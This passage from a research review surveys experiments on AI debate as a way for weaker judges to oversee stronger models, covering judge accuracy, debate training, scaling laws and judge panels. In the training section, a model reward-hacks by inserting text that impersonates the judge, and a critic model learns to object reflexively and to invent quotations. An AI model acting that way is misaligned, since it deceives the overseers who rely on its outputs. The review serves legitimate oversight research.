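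In the same year, Zachary Kenton and a team at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of advantage. When judges couldn't see the text, they did better with debate than with no help. The results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge saw the whole problem but was less capable. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate also helps less in reading tasks when the judge can see the text. They suspect that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

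The experiments therefore give good support to the prediction that a stronger system helps when the judge lacks information. Oversight of advanced AI depends more on the case where the judge lacks skill, because developers can't supply skill the way they can supply a missing document.

### One adviser or two opponents

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each, and chose again.

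The debates raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges) to 57.6% (53 of 92). Among judges who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% (41 of 80) to 48.8% (39 of 80).

The contrast is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below chance, so random guessing would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. After the sessions, the two groups were nine points apart, and with so few judges a difference of that size could easily be luck. The design also handicapped the adviser by making it defend the false statement in about half of the sessions, so a judge who always believed it would have scored about 50%.

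Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap by letting the adviser choose its own answer. A strong model wrote a program or answered a visual logic puzzle, then defended its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

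Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two. For those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. For the pairs that benefited, leaving out the later speeches changed at most 6% of the verdicts. In the theoretical protocols, by contrast, each round narrows the dispute until the judge can check what remains. The experiment therefore supports having a critic, but it provides little evidence about whether a long debate can help a judge reach conclusions that a single critique can't.

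AI judges don't always benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues also tested them without telling them what to believe beforehand:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. These judges already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did and more chances to be misled by it. A single adviser also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

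An adviser's effect depends heavily on whether it is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested two AI judges on claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Advisers arguing for the truth raised the judges' accuracy, but confident advisers arguing for a falsehood lowered it sharply. Debate was more robust, although the result for one judge, GPT-4o, depended on who spoke first and how strong the debaters were.

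On balance, the evidence favours two opposing advisers over one, as expected from the theory of untrusted oracles. But some judges do worse after a debate than alone, so an overseer can't assume that adding an opponent is harmless.

### Debaters trained to win

Debate is a training method, but most experiments have tested it without training the debaters. Training could make debaters better at exposing errors or better at fooling the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points after the debaters had trained against each other. Training single advisers to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

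Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further by training a model to produce correct solutions, using only a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The problems resembled those in a competition for strong high-school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of them and didn't change during training. The model being trained, Alice, initially solved slightly fewer than the judge but soon overtook it.

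In the baseline, the judge read only Alice's solution. In the debate version, it also read a short critique by Bob, the same model in a different role. Bob's reward was the share of the judge's votes that Alice did not win. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
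|---|---|
| Judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The two-point advantage is based on three training runs without Bob and four with him. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability above 99.8% that debate is better, but acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

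A larger difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. The difference matters because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

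Bob himself did not become honest. The usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because he earned nothing by agreeing that Alice was right, and he objected to skipped steps or ambiguous wording. In preliminary runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers capped his critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain the players.

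In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Honest provers in interactive proofs can face a similar difficulty.

These results strengthen the case for an opponent, at least in mathematics. They don't show that training leads to the equilibrium the theorems describe, in which honesty is the best strategy for both sides. Guan and Hou trained smaller models to play the prover and the estimator, but didn't get the roles to work at all.

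### How far the systems are ahead of the judge

If an overseer gains from a system's extra ability, a larger difference in ability might bring a larger gain. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, which allows a rough check of this idea. The table shows how many problems each model solved by itself and how much the critic improved the judge's score. In model names that end in B, the number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights.

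| Debater and judge | Task | Solved by the debater | Solved by the judge | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |
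| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The two pairs with the largest gaps in ability gained the most or nearly the most. Among the three programming pairs, however, the pair with the largest gap gained nothing, and two with almost equal gaps had different results.

Elasky and colleagues found that a better predictor is how well the critic can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, compared with a judge who sees only the solution. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this than the judge. The judges in those pairs also checked less once they had a critic. In a sample of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the share in which it worked through the problem itself fell from 67–82% with an adviser to 16–31% with a critic.

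In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the judge was about as accurate as its critic. That is a good outcome only if the critic is trying to be right. Nobody had trained these critics to deceive. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general law.

Kenton and colleagues instead weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Alice then exploited it faster, but a further round in which she answered Bob's critique made up for much of the damage. Her accuracy came close to what the normal judge achieved with Bob's critique alone. The normal judge had gained nothing from this extra round, so a weaker judge can benefit more from a longer debate. However, Alice and Bob also became more aggressive, and Bob often invented quotations.

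In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to express success as a function of the difference in ability. They measured general ability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two models. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven.

They then had language models play four games that represent oversight, including debate. In the debate game, two models defended opposite answers for three rounds and a third judged them. The questions came from four existing sets, with 20 from each. Every model got one rating as a judge and another as a debater, chosen so that the formula

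p = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

matched the observed results as closely as possible. Here J is the judge's rating in the game, D is the debaters' rating, and p is the probability that the judge picks the right answer. A judge rated 100 points above the debaters would be right 64% of the time.

On three of the four question sets, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge. The result for debaters makes sense when one side is right, since extra skill helps both sides. On the fourth set, the ratings were mostly flat for both judges and debaters.

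Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to project what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then became the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Every step must succeed, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities of success. They then chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall success rate. For a total difference of 400 points in general ability, the projected success rate was 51.7% in the debate game and between 9% and 14% in the other three games.

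The figure for debate is less encouraging than the comparison suggests, because a judge who guesses is right half the time in a debate but almost never wins the other games. It is also an extrapolation to a gap of 400 points, since the models' general ratings ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377. And the ratings can't show whether the gain from debate grows with the difference in ability, because they don't measure how often judges would have been right without a debate.

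The experiments therefore partly support the prediction. A stronger system helps the judge if it is also better than the judge at recognising errors and if the judge uses what the system tells it, but being better at solving problems isn't enough on its own.

### Asking the same source again

In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's reward was always the average of eight separate verdicts by the same judge. Averaging made the reward less noisy by reducing the effect of independent errors, but it can't correct a fixed error, which the judge repeats in all eight verdicts. Without Bob's critique, Alice still learned to exploit the judge.

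The judge's weaknesses were also similar from one problem to the next. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, Alice's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than her mathematical skill did. They suggest that a flaw in the judge may be exploitable on almost any question, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. These errors are worse than the fixed errors of the simple oracle model, where a wrong answer to one question doesn't help an opponent with the next.

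A second adviser of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. In two of the programming pairs, Elasky and colleagues let two copies of the stronger model argue independently for their own solutions. The judge still did worse than it did with a critic, even though two advisers took more computing power than one.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges. They gave some judges on each panel a true general belief about the topic and the others a false one, so the researchers partly caused the judges' mistakes. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, which is not a significant improvement. Discussion among seven copies didn't help. When the seven judges came from five different models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

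Discussion also let wrong majorities persuade judges who had been right. On panels of three copies, a judge who alone held the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the false belief adopted the right answer only 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed on mixed panels.

Voting improved the accuracy of human judges surprisingly little. After debates, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, compared with about 61% for individuals in the same data. Counting confident votes more heavily raised accuracy to 65.3%. Voting may have helped so little because the participants shared misconceptions about these topics, or because the groups were small.

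The data support the prediction that repeating a query does not remove shared errors. They also suggest that an extra query is more useful when it goes to a different model, or to a critic with the opposite aim, than to another copy of the same model. None of these experiments measured how different two models must be before their errors stop coinciding.

### Judging research proposals

All the debate experiments used questions with known answers. An overseer of AI systems that do research would also have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models do this without an adviser or a debate.

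Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then revise their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two scores differed by at least two points. A model passes a pair if it prefers the proposal the researchers scored higher.

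The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. Because there were only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

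TASTE doesn't test any of the four predictions, because the judges had no help. It does show the kind of judgment a protocol would have to rely on for questions that have no agreed program. Human judgments are less reliable than the 77% figure suggests, since it applies only to pairs chosen for their clear scores. The researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussing them. If an overseer treats human judgment as an oracle for such questions, the answer depends a good deal on which person it asks.

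### Fixed question sets and complexity classes

These success rates cannot confirm that debate reaches PSPACE or any other complexity class, because a lookup table could answer any fixed set of questions just as well. Even a perfect score on 976 programming problems would not confirm or rule out any class.

A success rate above two thirds doesn't meet the definition of an interactive proof either, although the definition contains the same number. The definition requires the verifier to be right with probability at least 2/3 on every statement, where the probability comes from the verifier's own coin tosses. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, 74.7% is the share of problems that Alice solved, and she may fail every time on some of the rest.

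Bad results can't refute the theorems either. The theorems assume that the debaters play well and the judge applies the rules correctly. The fall in Gemma-3-4B's accuracy shows only that real debates can violate these assumptions.

We could learn more about growth from an experiment that kept the judge fixed and made the problems longer. The debate about counting primes would suit this, since it should take about 10, 20 and 40 rounds for the primes up to 2^10, 2^20 and 2^40. If the judge stayed accurate while its reading grew at this rate, the protocol would have scaled as predicted over that range. The rewinding experiment similarly varied the size of its computations, but used conventional programs as provers. With language models as debaters, accuracy would probably drop once the debaters could no longer count the primes themselves, and the experiment would show how far this point is beyond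 the judge's own ability.
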